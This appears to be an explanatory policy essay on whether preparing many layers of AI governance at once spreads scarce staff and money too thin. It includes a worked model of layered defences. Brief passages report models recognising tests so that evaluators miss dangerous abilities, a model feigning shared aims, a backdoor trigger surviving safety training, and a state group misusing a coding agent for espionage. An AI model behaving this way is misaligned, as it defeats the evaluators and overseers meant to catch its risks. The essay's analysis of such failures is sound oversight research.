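# Fragmented or unified AI governance: does preparing many layers at once spread resources too thin?

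## What the layers of AI governance are, and what is scarce

AI governance covers the laws, technical standards, company policies and public programmes meant to limit harm from AI. For the most capable AI, most of this work has so far focused on the model, which developers test and restrict before release. Some researchers want governments and companies to prepare other governance layers now, meaning other points at which someone can govern AI. These include the products that companies build on models, the cloud providers that run the models, and society's ability to recover when something goes wrong. Critics answer that there is too little staff, money and attention for so many projects at once. Which side is right depends on what each layer involves, how ready it is, and which resources are scarce.

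### Why governance settled on the model

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data, whereas ordinary software follows hand-written instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. They first pre-train a base model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. To sell the result, a company combines the model with other software into a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access.

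A capability test, or evaluation, measures how well a model performs tasks relevant to a danger, such as breaking into computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such testing as the dominant method at this stage. Companies tie safeguards to the results through if-then commitments, which set in advance a capability threshold for an area of risk and the safeguards the company will apply if a model crosses it. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The tests, the safeguards and the security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are all part of model-level governance, meaning measures based on what a given model can do.

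Regulators had good reasons to begin there, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) sets out. For several years, capability grew mainly with the data and computation used in pre-training, and predictably enough that a regulator could use a training run's inputs to estimate roughly what kind of advance to expect. Large runs need enough chips and energy for a government to track. Only rich companies could afford them, so rules could apply to firms well able to bear the cost without burdening ordinary users. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) estimates that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that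 five to ten US firms work at this level.

Lawmakers therefore wrote training computation into their rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶. Such thresholds date quickly because frontier training computation is growing fivefold each year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, the frontier moves from the lower threshold to the higher one in about 17 months. Epoch AI also projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed the higher threshold by 2030, so regulators that once had a handful of models to watch would have many more.

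Model-level governance is still the most developed layer, and governments keep adding to it. A US executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking ability. Under the order, participating developers give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

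Tests have become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability before release. Restrictions on a closed model also help for only a limited time. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months.

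### Gains that do not come from the model

Much of the case for further layers rests on a change in where capability comes from. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model, and divides them into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, a developer subject to model-level rules, and the other two work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

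Inference is the use of a finished model, and inference gain is the improvement that comes from using more computation at that stage, usually by letting the model reason for longer or try many answers in parallel. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2025, outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Testing a model with one amount of computation therefore does not show what it can do with more.

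People produce systems gain by adding tools, elaborate instructions, teams of cooperating agents, and connecting software, called scaffolding, around a model. Google's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first agent of its type to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker. Scaffolding costs little compared with pre-training, and once somebody publishes a good recipe, others can copy it freely.

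With asset gain, the improvement comes from something the developer never had, such as classified data, restricted hardware or government expertise. For example, an intelligence agency might connect a model to its own store of undisclosed software flaws. The evidence for asset gain is much thinner. Goemans and colleagues give no measured case, and one is hard to obtain because the assets are secret. The closest support they cite is research from 2023 in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computation would have.

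Ball and Ramakrishnan show that inference gain can let a capable model fall below a legal compute threshold. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

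### The layers beyond the model

System governance puts duties on companies that build products on a model. Most of these products, such as language-learning apps, do not extend what AI can do, and Goemans and colleagues see little use in requiring more of their makers than existing law does. But the maker of a coding assistant far more capable than its base model could test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, much as model developers do. This layer is partly ready, since product liability, data protection and consumer law already apply to many of these firms, but regulators would still have to find the few products that matter among a very large number.

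Entity governance means rules for the organisation that develops or deploys AI. A company's board and safety staff carry them out, overseen by a regulator where the law provides one. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Such duties can address dangers that no model test detects, such as the theft of an algorithmic secret or sabotage by an employee. Brundage argues in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* that because company policies change more slowly than products, outside reviewers with limited time can take on fewer targets and assess each one better.

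Entity-based regulation looks like the closest to ready of the layers beyond the model. US financial and insurance regulators have long worked this way, and the largest AI developers already have written safety policies that an outsider could check them against. It does little about open-weight models used by people outside large companies. Goemans and colleagues also warn that it can become box-ticking and that licences may favour incumbents.

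AI agents pursue tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision, and agent governance sets what they may do, who answers for them and how they deal with one another. One measure is to give each agent a unique identifier, so that an investigator can trace an action to whoever deployed the agent. The firms that deploy agents would do most of the work, while software vendors would supply tools and standards bodies would supply common formats. Tools for use inside a single company are already on sale, and *AGL-1* (2026) lists agent identity products from Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS.

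Far less governance exists between companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts with the easy case, in which one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions, and moves on to agents that cross organisational boundaries. At every stage it finds problems that no single organisation can solve. The US government's testing centre began an initiative on agent standards only in February 2026 (Almeida, 2026, *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*).

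Under cloud governance, companies that rent out computing power could verify their customers' identities, scan some activity for signs of misuse, or watch for unusual surges in computation. Goemans and colleagues think these methods work best together. For example, opening particular logs might be justified if an automated filter raises a warning during a surge and the customer has no legitimate purpose on file. This layer is the least ready. Critics have objected that identity checks conflict with privacy rules, monitoring customers who run their own models on rented hardware may require technology that is not yet mature, and nobody has examined the commercial and legal feasibility in depth.

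Societal resilience is society's ability to absorb and recover from harm that the other layers let through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as joint work for companies, governments and others, and includes AI tools for defenders and better public understanding of scams and fake content. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 recommends that agencies require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers with robust screening. Goemans and colleagues cite this as a mandate, but the think tank IFP points out that the plan does not bind agencies. Other resilience work is mostly still research, including a programme at the UK's AI Security Institute that studies how people use AI in practice.

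### What is scarce

Technical staff are the hardest resource to spread across layers. The US testing centre, CAISSI (until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), needs people who could earn more in industry, and IFP puts the full cost of each at about $350,000 a year. Testing is laborious because testers must experiment with scaffolding to find a model's best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it brute-forced an answer or failed because the question was faulty. System and agent governance would require the same skills, so the layers compete for the same people.

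IFP calculated in 2026 that the centre had about $15 million for the year, including part of a temporary loan, but would need $26 million for a minimal version of its tasks and $84 million for all of them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the regular allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. That $10 million would pay for 28 technical staff at $350,000 each and leave almost nothing for computing. More money would not solve all of the centre's problems, since in November 2026 it also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

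Legislators' time limits how quickly any of this can change. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that members of the House tried in June 2026 to give the centre closer to the $100 million proposed in a broader draft bill. A procedural rule stopped their amendments, and the bill they sought to amend kept its $20 million ceiling. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that many legislators and regulators are generalists with little time to study AI, and that their attention and competence would be scarce "even if money were no object".

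Firms, too, have limited compliance staff. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and larger corporate users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected consumers' access to jobs, credit or other important services. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill to mean that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad. This reading is broad, but a cautious legal department might well adopt it.

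All these resources go into setting up a layer, which takes staff, money and time before it prevents anything. IFP's budget allots $24.6 million a year to developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million to monitoring the field and running the tests. Once engineers have built a test, it can be used for years and they can move to other work. Setting up several layers at once therefore takes the most resources at the beginning, when there are the fewest experts.

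### Layers and authorities

An authority is a body with power to make or enforce rules. The number of authorities can differ from the number of layers, because one authority may run several layers or share a layer with others.

| | One authority | Several authorities |
|---|---|---|
| **One layer** | The US National Security Agency sets the standard for classified model tests and decides which models meet it | Several US states each set their own computing threshold for the same models |
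| **Several layers** | An aviation regulator certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and oversees airlines | Separate bodies make rules for models, for companies and for uses such as housing or credit |

Fragmentation is the division of one subject among several authorities whose scope, membership or rules differ. Critics call this a patchwork when the rules overlap, conflict or leave gaps. Fragmentation can arise even within a single layer, such as the regulation of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that states might disagree on whether a failed training run, or the computation used to generate artificial training data, counts towards a threshold. The same model could then be covered by the law in one state but not in another.

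A single authority can avoid such contradictions and still be overstretched. Caputo raises this worry about the EU's AI Office, asking how it will spread scarce resources across everything the AI Act might cover. Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that early diversification both spreads resources thin and creates a fragmented patchwork. They reply that waiting risks leaving governance unprepared, but they don't address the two problems separately. Each problem has different remedies. More staff or fewer layers would help with thin resources, while fewer authorities or better coordination between them would help with a patchwork.

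## The arguments for concentrating and for preparing early

Goemans and colleagues give the objection to their own proposal a single sentence and attribute it to unnamed critics. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The staff, money and political attention available for governing AI will not grow much in the next few years.
2. The layers beyond the model are immature, and nobody yet knows how to run most of them well.
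3. Each layer has a set-up cost, which someone must pay before the layer prevents any harm.
4. Effort spent on the model still prevents more harm than the same effort spent elsewhere.
5. Therefore, a government or company that starts several layers now will weaken the one that works best and end up with a patchwork of weak ones.

The argument depends largely on the claim about the model. Scarcity forces a choice between layers but doesn't determine which to choose, so someone who saw only that resources were short could still want to put everything into cloud governance. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations of systems gain ran on models at or near the frontier, which supports the claim. A safeguard in a model also applies to every product that uses the model, whereas a rule for one coding assistant governs only that assistant.

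Part of Goemans and colleagues' analysis also supports the critics. They observe that simple additions, such as basic tool use, help less as models become more competent, but that elaborate systems of agents and tools can gain more when the base model is strong. If so, whoever controls the strongest models also controls much of what engineers can do with them. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it for espionage. Goemans and colleagues cite the case as a danger of systems gain, but the scaffold depended on a closed model, and the model's developer, Anthropic, disrupted the campaign.

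The premise about fixed resources is only partly true. Testing products and agents draws on the same specialists as testing models. But cloud providers would use their own staff to verify customers' identities, and few of the people who screen orders for synthetic DNA could test models instead, so cancelling those projects would free few testers.

The critics are probably right that rules for most of the newer layers would work badly today. Working on those layers now can still be worthwhile, because a layer matures only if somebody works on it. Thin layers become a patchwork only if different authorities run them without coordinating.

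Still, rules made too early can also do harm. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, an early attempt to govern what people do with computers. Read literally, people could be jailed under it for sharing a password with their spouse or visiting non-work websites from an office computer. A hasty law on AI agents could likewise criminalise ordinary uses that its drafters had not imagined.

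### Falling returns and long lead times

Goemans and colleagues answer that model-level work is becoming less effective. They say developers may fail to discover what a model can do, or may discover a dangerous ability and fail to restrain it, and the harm from each missed ability may also grow. They focus on the failure to discover abilities because non-model gains make this failure more likely. Before release, a developer would have to anticipate every tool, scaffold and amount of computation that outsiders might later try.

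Advocates of preparing early dispute the claim that the model is still the main point of leverage. They argue that the most dangerous abilities may remain at the frontier, but the abilities available to everyone keep rising, so more people can do serious harm. For example, recursive self-aggregation, which uses extra computation when the model answers, let the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Safeguards on the strongest closed models don't constrain someone who runs a small model on their own hardware.

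This is good evidence that model-level governance misses something, but weaker evidence that resources should move. Goemans and colleagues say only that the relative returns to model-level work "may diminish", and they don't measure the decline. Those returns could fall a long way and still exceed the returns at every other layer. Deciding whether to move resources requires comparing how much harm one more tester would prevent at the model with how much the same person would prevent elsewhere, and the paper has figures for neither.

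The argument that preparation takes time is stronger. Cloud governance, for instance, raises questions about privacy law, customers' contracts, coordination between competing providers, and confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the machine's owner while processing it. More money could help answer some of these questions faster, but a government that began only after a disaster would still have to answer them all. Goemans and colleagues therefore argue against waiting until model-level governance has demonstrably failed.

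Regulators of any new technology face a version of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Risks are easier to deal with early, when they are still uncertain, than later, when they are clear. Preparation is a sensible response because it produces knowledge without fixing the rules.

There is some historical reason to doubt that governments will pay for much early preparation. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. Governments can sometimes move quickly, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, but they can also hesitate for a long time even when scientists largely agree, as they have on climate change. If AI follows the usual pattern, most of the money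 for new layers will arrive after a disaster, whatever anyone recommends now. Early work would then matter because officials would have tested designs to fund.

### What Goemans and colleagues ask for

Their recommendations are much more modest than their list of layers. They want researchers, companies and government testing institutes to measure non-model gains better. They suggest that developers watch social media, code repositories and agent leaderboards for new ways of making a model more dangerous. They call for better forecasts of how far an enhanced model will outperform its base model. Such forecasts look most feasible for inference gain. They also ask researchers to study whether system, entity, agent and cloud governance could work.

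None of this requires a new law, and most of it would improve model-level governance. Model-level governance would also improve if testers followed another of their suggestions and estimated what an attacker with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the absolute limit of its abilities.

The preparation proposed is modest, which answers much of the objection that it would spread resources too thin. The regular budget of the US testing centre would pay for about 28 technical staff. Spreading them evenly over six layers would leave fewer than five people on each, and probably none of the layers would work well. But if the centre moved only three people to feasibility studies, 25 would still be testing models.

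But the case for starting early rests on how long layers take to build, and a feasibility study is only the first step. If a disaster came in two years, a government that had completed only feasibility studies would still have no trained inspectors, legal powers or agreements with cloud providers. Having those ready would mean paying much of the set-up cost in advance, and the objection about thin resources would apply again. Goemans and colleagues can weaken that objection by asking for less, but governments would then be less prepared.

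Their paper also doesn't estimate how much money, staff or time any layer would take to prepare. It does not rank the layers, and it gives no criteria for giving up on one, although it accepts that some obstacles may be insurmountable. IFP's budget for the US testing centre sets aside more for developing tests and standards than for running them, which suggests that preparation can be expensive. Without an estimate of the staff needed, it is hard to tell whether preparing early would take a few people away from work on models or hundreds.

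### Too few safety staff for too many products

Safety staff can also be spread too thin when nobody adds a layer of governance. Brundage's *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy* compares the development and use of AI to bread, and safety and security work to butter. Only a tiny fraction of the industry's talent works on making each company, system or product safe and secure against theft. More people and money are going into safety, but AI development and use are growing faster. Models are becoming more capable, which makes them riskier and more tempting to steal, while new companies appear and the pressure to release products rises. Brundage expects policymakers to have the same trouble as they assess risks and enforce reporting rules across a growing number of companies, models and products.

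The problem depends on the ratio of safety staff to products. If the number of safety staff grew by half while the number of products doubled, each product would get a quarter less attention than before, even though the field employed more people than ever. Brundage gives no such figures, so the essay makes the problem plausible without showing how bad it is.

Critics of new layers can use this argument because it supports their premise that skilled people are scarce. But it also creates a difficulty for them, because a regulator that deals only with models will be stretched even without new layers as the number of powerful models grows. Entity governance could reduce its workload, since examining how a few frontier companies manage risk may take fewer people than examining everything they release.

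An obvious remedy for a shortage of AI safety staff is to reduce the amount of AI development they have to cover at once. Governments could merge development into fewer projects, perhaps a single one modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states fund together. They could also slow development down, which would give the same staff more time for each system. Brundage raises both ideas but doubts that either follows from the shortage. Merging projects would reduce competition, which could make innovation less efficient and help authoritarian countries take the lead. Political and legal barriers might prevent a merger even if it were a good idea. A merged project might also advance so quickly that its safety staff, though concentrated in one place, had no more time than before.

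Brundage finds partial measures more interesting. Companies might secure their data centres jointly while still competing on products, or governments might require them to share what they learn about safety. AI could also automate some of the work, such as security engineering. That would weaken the assumption that resources are fixed, but only if the automated work grew faster than the number of things to protect.

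### One international body or many

Internationally, the dispute is about how many authorities there should be, whereas Goemans and colleagues are concerned with how many layers. According to *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have all called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to regulate the most capable models. A single body would avoid some waste, but it could fail in ways that many bodies would not.

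Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of trade, environmental and other treaties and found that separate bodies duplicate one another's work. Each needs its own secretariat, and AI bodies must also hire machine-learning experts, who are in high demand. Countries must send people to every meeting and report to every body. Rich countries can afford this, but poorer ones and civil society groups often cannot, so fragmentation tends to exclude them.

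Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. The treaty helped protect the ozone layer but added to global warming, until countries amended it at Kigali. By contrast, most trade rules came under one body, the World Trade Organization (WTO). It became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules.

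Yet central bodies are slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Trade talks in 1947 took eight months to reach a 26% tariff cut among 19 countries, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. AI is especially hard to negotiate over because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest, and companies know more about the technology than governments do.

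A central body can also be brittle once it exists. Lobbyists need to capture only one institution, although Cihon and colleagues note that powerful actors can also dominate a fragmented system because they can afford to send people to every forum. If the central body fails, everything it oversees suffers, whereas separate bodies would all have to fail at once to do as much damage. Separate bodies offer less protection if they all rely on the same experts or overlook the same danger.

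Strict rules can also keep countries out. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A central AI body would probably face the same choice between strict rules and wide membership.

Cihon and colleagues took neither side. They thought a well-designed central body could help, but a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would be hard to replace. They recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies contradicted one another, coordinated their work and filled gaps. A later journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, also takes neither side. They also warned that building a central body could use up scarce political attention and move discussions away from experienced institutions. The critics' objection that new layers take resources to set up therefore applies to unification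 too.

### How many bodies there are

Estimates of the number of international AI bodies depend on what one counts. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johannes Geith and two co-authors had coded more than a hundred institutions by 2025. The mapping described in Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* covers only 2015 to 2024, and governments have added more institutions since.

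The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where a new scientific panel presented a report by 40 experts, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Nine days after the meeting ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan among the signatories.

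The number of institutions makes the system look more substantial than it is. Guey and colleagues scored fifteen prominent institutions and agreements, including the EU's AI Act, on whether they had a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Seven of the fifteen had two or fewer of these features. One of the seven was WAICO, which was scored a month before it was founded. Bodies without staff or budgets use few resources directly, although governments still spend time negotiating their creation and attending their meetings.

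Chesterman reports a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries belonged to none. High participation costs may explain part of this gap, as Cihon and colleagues would predict, but some bodies also select their members. Guey and colleagues found that several Western-led bodies concentrate on rights and safety and admit only countries that share certain political values. China's proposed design for WAICO had no such requirement and put economic development first.

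This makes it hard to treat fragmentation as a planning mistake that better coordination would fix. Guey and colleagues see WAICO partly as what political scientists call competitive regime creation, in which countries dissatisfied with existing institutions build a rival. The countries that would have to create a single body disagree about what it should do and have shown little willingness to pay for one. Chesterman writes that when UN members discussed the matter at a 2024 summit, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious design.

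Chesterman adds that a small number of companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. At that summit, governments adopted an agreement that committed them to several actions but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. A single international body without power over these companies might achieve no more than a hundred such bodies would.

### Living with fragmentation

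Several writers conclude that governments should work with the bodies they have. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) take a middle position. They think the existing set of institutions is weak and that rivalry between countries seriously hinders cooperation, so they propose strengthening those institutions and coordinating them better.

In a Brookings Institution essay, Kerry and colleagues go further and argue that many bodies are better than one. Their model is the internet, which no central body governs. A network offers several routes to the same goal, so if one body stalls, another may succeed. Some bodies will duplicate others' work, but Kerry and colleagues see this as natural experiments that show which approaches work. They admit that the internet is also a warning, because its engineers had to add security and privacy later.

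The comparison is limited because no mechanism automatically passes a safety institute's duties to another institute when it loses its funding, the way internet equipment reroutes data when a cable breaks. Kerry and colleagues also invoke Metcalfe's law, which relates the benefits of a network to the square of the number of its connection points. The potential coordination work grows in much the same way, since fifteen bodies form 105 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs have no need to talk, but someone has to spend time on every pair whose rules overlap.

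The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, treats fragmentation more as a fact than as a benefit. According to its essay *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, the EU, China, US states and dozens of countries are making incompatible rules, and the companies that learn to deal with them will shape AI's future. Much of AI governance is likely to develop where people use the technology, such as in banks, drug laboratories and hospitals, according to the essay. That would add system-level rules one sector at a time, without anyone deciding to create a new layer of governance.

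Large companies are best placed to follow this advice. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 discussion among policy specialists. Some of them said that reconciling overlapping duties burdens small organisations and public bodies most. They argued that the effort spent comparing definitions and forms could go into safer practices instead. But the participants did not want complete uniformity, because countries might agree only on the weakest common standard.

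They were discussing *Decoding AI Governance*, which Partnership on AI produced with Microsoft. Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups. The report sorts AI policies by how detailed they are, from broad declarations down to technical standards. The number of levels grew from eight in 2020 to 15 in 2025, but these are kinds of document, not governance layers as Goemans and colleagues use the term.

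The paper proposes guides that link the documents without merging them. A guide could show, for example, that a company following one country's framework already meets most of an international standard. Writing guides would be far cheaper than founding a central authority, and could reduce duplicated paperwork. They would do little where countries disagree about substance, and someone would have to keep them up to date.

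### When more promises count for less

Floridi worries instead, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, that each new declaration can weaken the others. Governments promised to cooperate on AI at Bletchley in 2023 and made similar promises in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Floridi argues that issuing more principles without more enforcement reduces each principle's influence on what anyone does, just as printing more money without producing more goods reduces what each note buys. On this view, a layer that exists only on paper is worse than none, partly because people may believe that the principles protect them and stop pressing for real regulation.

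Floridi accepts that non-binding rules can lead to binding ones. Decades of voluntary principles on data protection led to the GDPR, the EU's binding privacy law, and earlier AI principles fed into the AI Act. To judge whether a non-binding document is likely to lead to a binding rule, Floridi looks for a review or expiry date, a stated plan and timetable for the binding rule, duties for named actors, and some monitoring or reporting. By this test, the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi mostly replace enforcement rather than prepare for it. The OECD's AI principles do better because its members, mostly rich countries, already review one another's policies.

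The argument is mainly philosophical, and the comparison with money does not show how much influence a declaration loses when another appears. Floridi accepts that the argument would fail if repeated declarations turned out to make binding agreements more likely. There is some precedent for this in human rights norms, which Chesterman points out grew partly because governments began with commitments that demanded little but that many countries could accept. But this took much of the twentieth century, and AI is changing far faster.

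Floridi's test would also be useful for early work on new governance layers. A voluntary scheme for identifying AI agents, for example, could set a review date, assign duties to named companies and require them to report problems. Officials would then learn whether to make the scheme binding. Without those features, it would still take up scarce staff time, and legislators might conclude that someone had already dealt with the problem.

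## When spreading effort helps: a worked model

Neither the critics of new layers nor Goemans and colleagues quantify their arguments, so this section uses a small model to show which figures would matter. The model's numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much harm a given number of staff prevents at any layer of AI governance. It shows whether each assumption favours spreading effort or concentrating it, but it can't be used to decide how many layers a real government should run.

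Suppose an authority has a budget of B staff and splits them equally over n layers, so that each layer has x = B/n people. A layer stops nothing until its staff exceed its set-up cost, F. Above that, it stops this share of dangerous cases:

c × (1 − e^(−k(x − F)))

The ceiling, c, is the largest share the layer could stop, however many people worked on it. The number k sets how quickly extra staff bring the layer towards its ceiling, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A dangerous case, such as someone seeking help with a biological weapon, does harm only if it gets past every layer, so the share that gets through them all is the product of the shares that each layer lets through.

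With c = 0.8, k = 0.05 and F = 10, a single layer with 40 staff has 30 left after set-up and lets through 38% of dangerous cases. If the authority splits the same 40 people evenly over two layers, each has only 10 left after set-up and lets through 69%. Together the two layers let through 47%, so the critics are right when there are 40 staff, but with 160 staff two layers let through fewer cases than one.

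| Number of layers | Let through with 40 staff | Let through with 160 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 20% |
| 2 | 47% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 67% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 100% | 4.9% |

Two layers work better than one once the authority has about 55 staff, three work better than two at about 95, and four work better than three at about 135, so each further layer is worthwhile only when the authority has roughly 40 more people. Even 160 staff can be spread too thin. Split across eight layers, they would let through more than twice as much as they would across four, and across sixteen they would stop nothing.

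### Why the ceiling matters

The case for several layers depends on the ceiling, c. If c were 1, a layer with enough staff could stop everything, and n layers would let through e^(−k(B − nF)). The number of layers matters here only through nF, the staff used for set-up. Each extra layer would take ten people away from useful work and add nothing, so a single layer would always do best. With 160 staff, one layer would let through 0.06% of cases and four layers would let through 0.25%.

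With a ceiling of 0.8, one layer lets through at least 20%, however many staff it has. Doubling its staff from 80 to 160 only lowers the share from 22% to 20%, so the extra 80 people would do far more good elsewhere. Two layers could in principle lower the share to 4%, and four to 0.16%. But each layer takes ten people to set up, which favours having fewer layers. If it took none, adding layers would always help, and if it took 20, two layers would not do better than one until the authority had about 80 staff.

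Model-level governance probably has a ceiling, because extra testers cannot stop models from recognising tests and cannot try every tool that outsiders will later build. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". But the height of the ceiling is unknown, and the model's result depends heavily on it. If one layer could stop up to 99% of cases, two layers would overtake it only at about 100 staff.

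A new layer can be worth opening even if, as the critics also say, effort spent on the model prevents more harm than effort spent elsewhere. Suppose the new layer has a ceiling of 0.4, half that of the model layer. With 160 staff split equally between them, the two let through 14%, against 20% for the model layer alone. The weaker layer becomes worth opening at about 96 staff instead of 55. The choice depends on how much the next person would add at each layer, and another person adds little at a layer close to its ceiling.

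### Layers that fail together

Engineers use the term "redundancy" for spare parts that do the same job. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), Landau defended redundancy in government too, where reformers usually treated overlapping agencies as waste. The article opens with an emergency landing, in which the pilot of Landau's plane landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to make up for a problem with the rudder. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

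Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) illustrates the idea with an example, quoted by the blog Farnam Street, of a car with two independent braking circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit failed one time in ten, both would fail together only one time in a hundred. The model above multiplies probabilities in the same way, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

A common-cause failure is one event or blind spot that defeats several layers at once. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 near Jakarta, although the plane could have flown on fewer. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. The extra engines and generators were good protection against random breakdowns but gave little protection against a single event that hit them together.

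Dung and Mai show how much it can matter whether safety measures fail independently. If ten measures each fail 10% of the time, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same cases, which is no better than having one measure.

They then compared seven ways of training or designing AI to behave safely against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all take few resources to add to current models, but the same five conditions could defeat all three. Two of these conditions are that a model pretends to share its developers' aims, and that judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.

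Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory, but they cite work that gives it some experimental support. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and three standard safety methods used together did not reliably remove the behaviour.

All seven methods belong to the model layer, so their shared weaknesses are a reason to look to other layers. A supplier's refusal to ship dangerous DNA to an unverified buyer does not depend on whether a model was honest in training. But other layers could easily inherit the model layer's blind spots. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers explain to the makers of AI products what their tests covered. If the developer missed a dangerous ability, a product maker who relied on those tests would probably miss it too. Goemans and colleagues also warn of monoculture, in which one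 or a few models become so dominant that the same subtle flaw appears everywhere. A cloud provider would have this problem if it screened its customers with the same model they were using.

To add common-cause failure to the worked model, suppose that in 10% of dangerous cases all the layers succeed or fail together, so that several layers stop no more than one would. If a single layer lets through a share q of dangerous cases, n layers now let through 0.9qⁿ + 0.1q. With 160 staff, the best number of layers falls from four to three, because three let through 5.1% and four let through 5.6%. Four layers do worse because dividing the staff among more layers makes each one weaker, and in the common-cause cases only one layer's strength counts.

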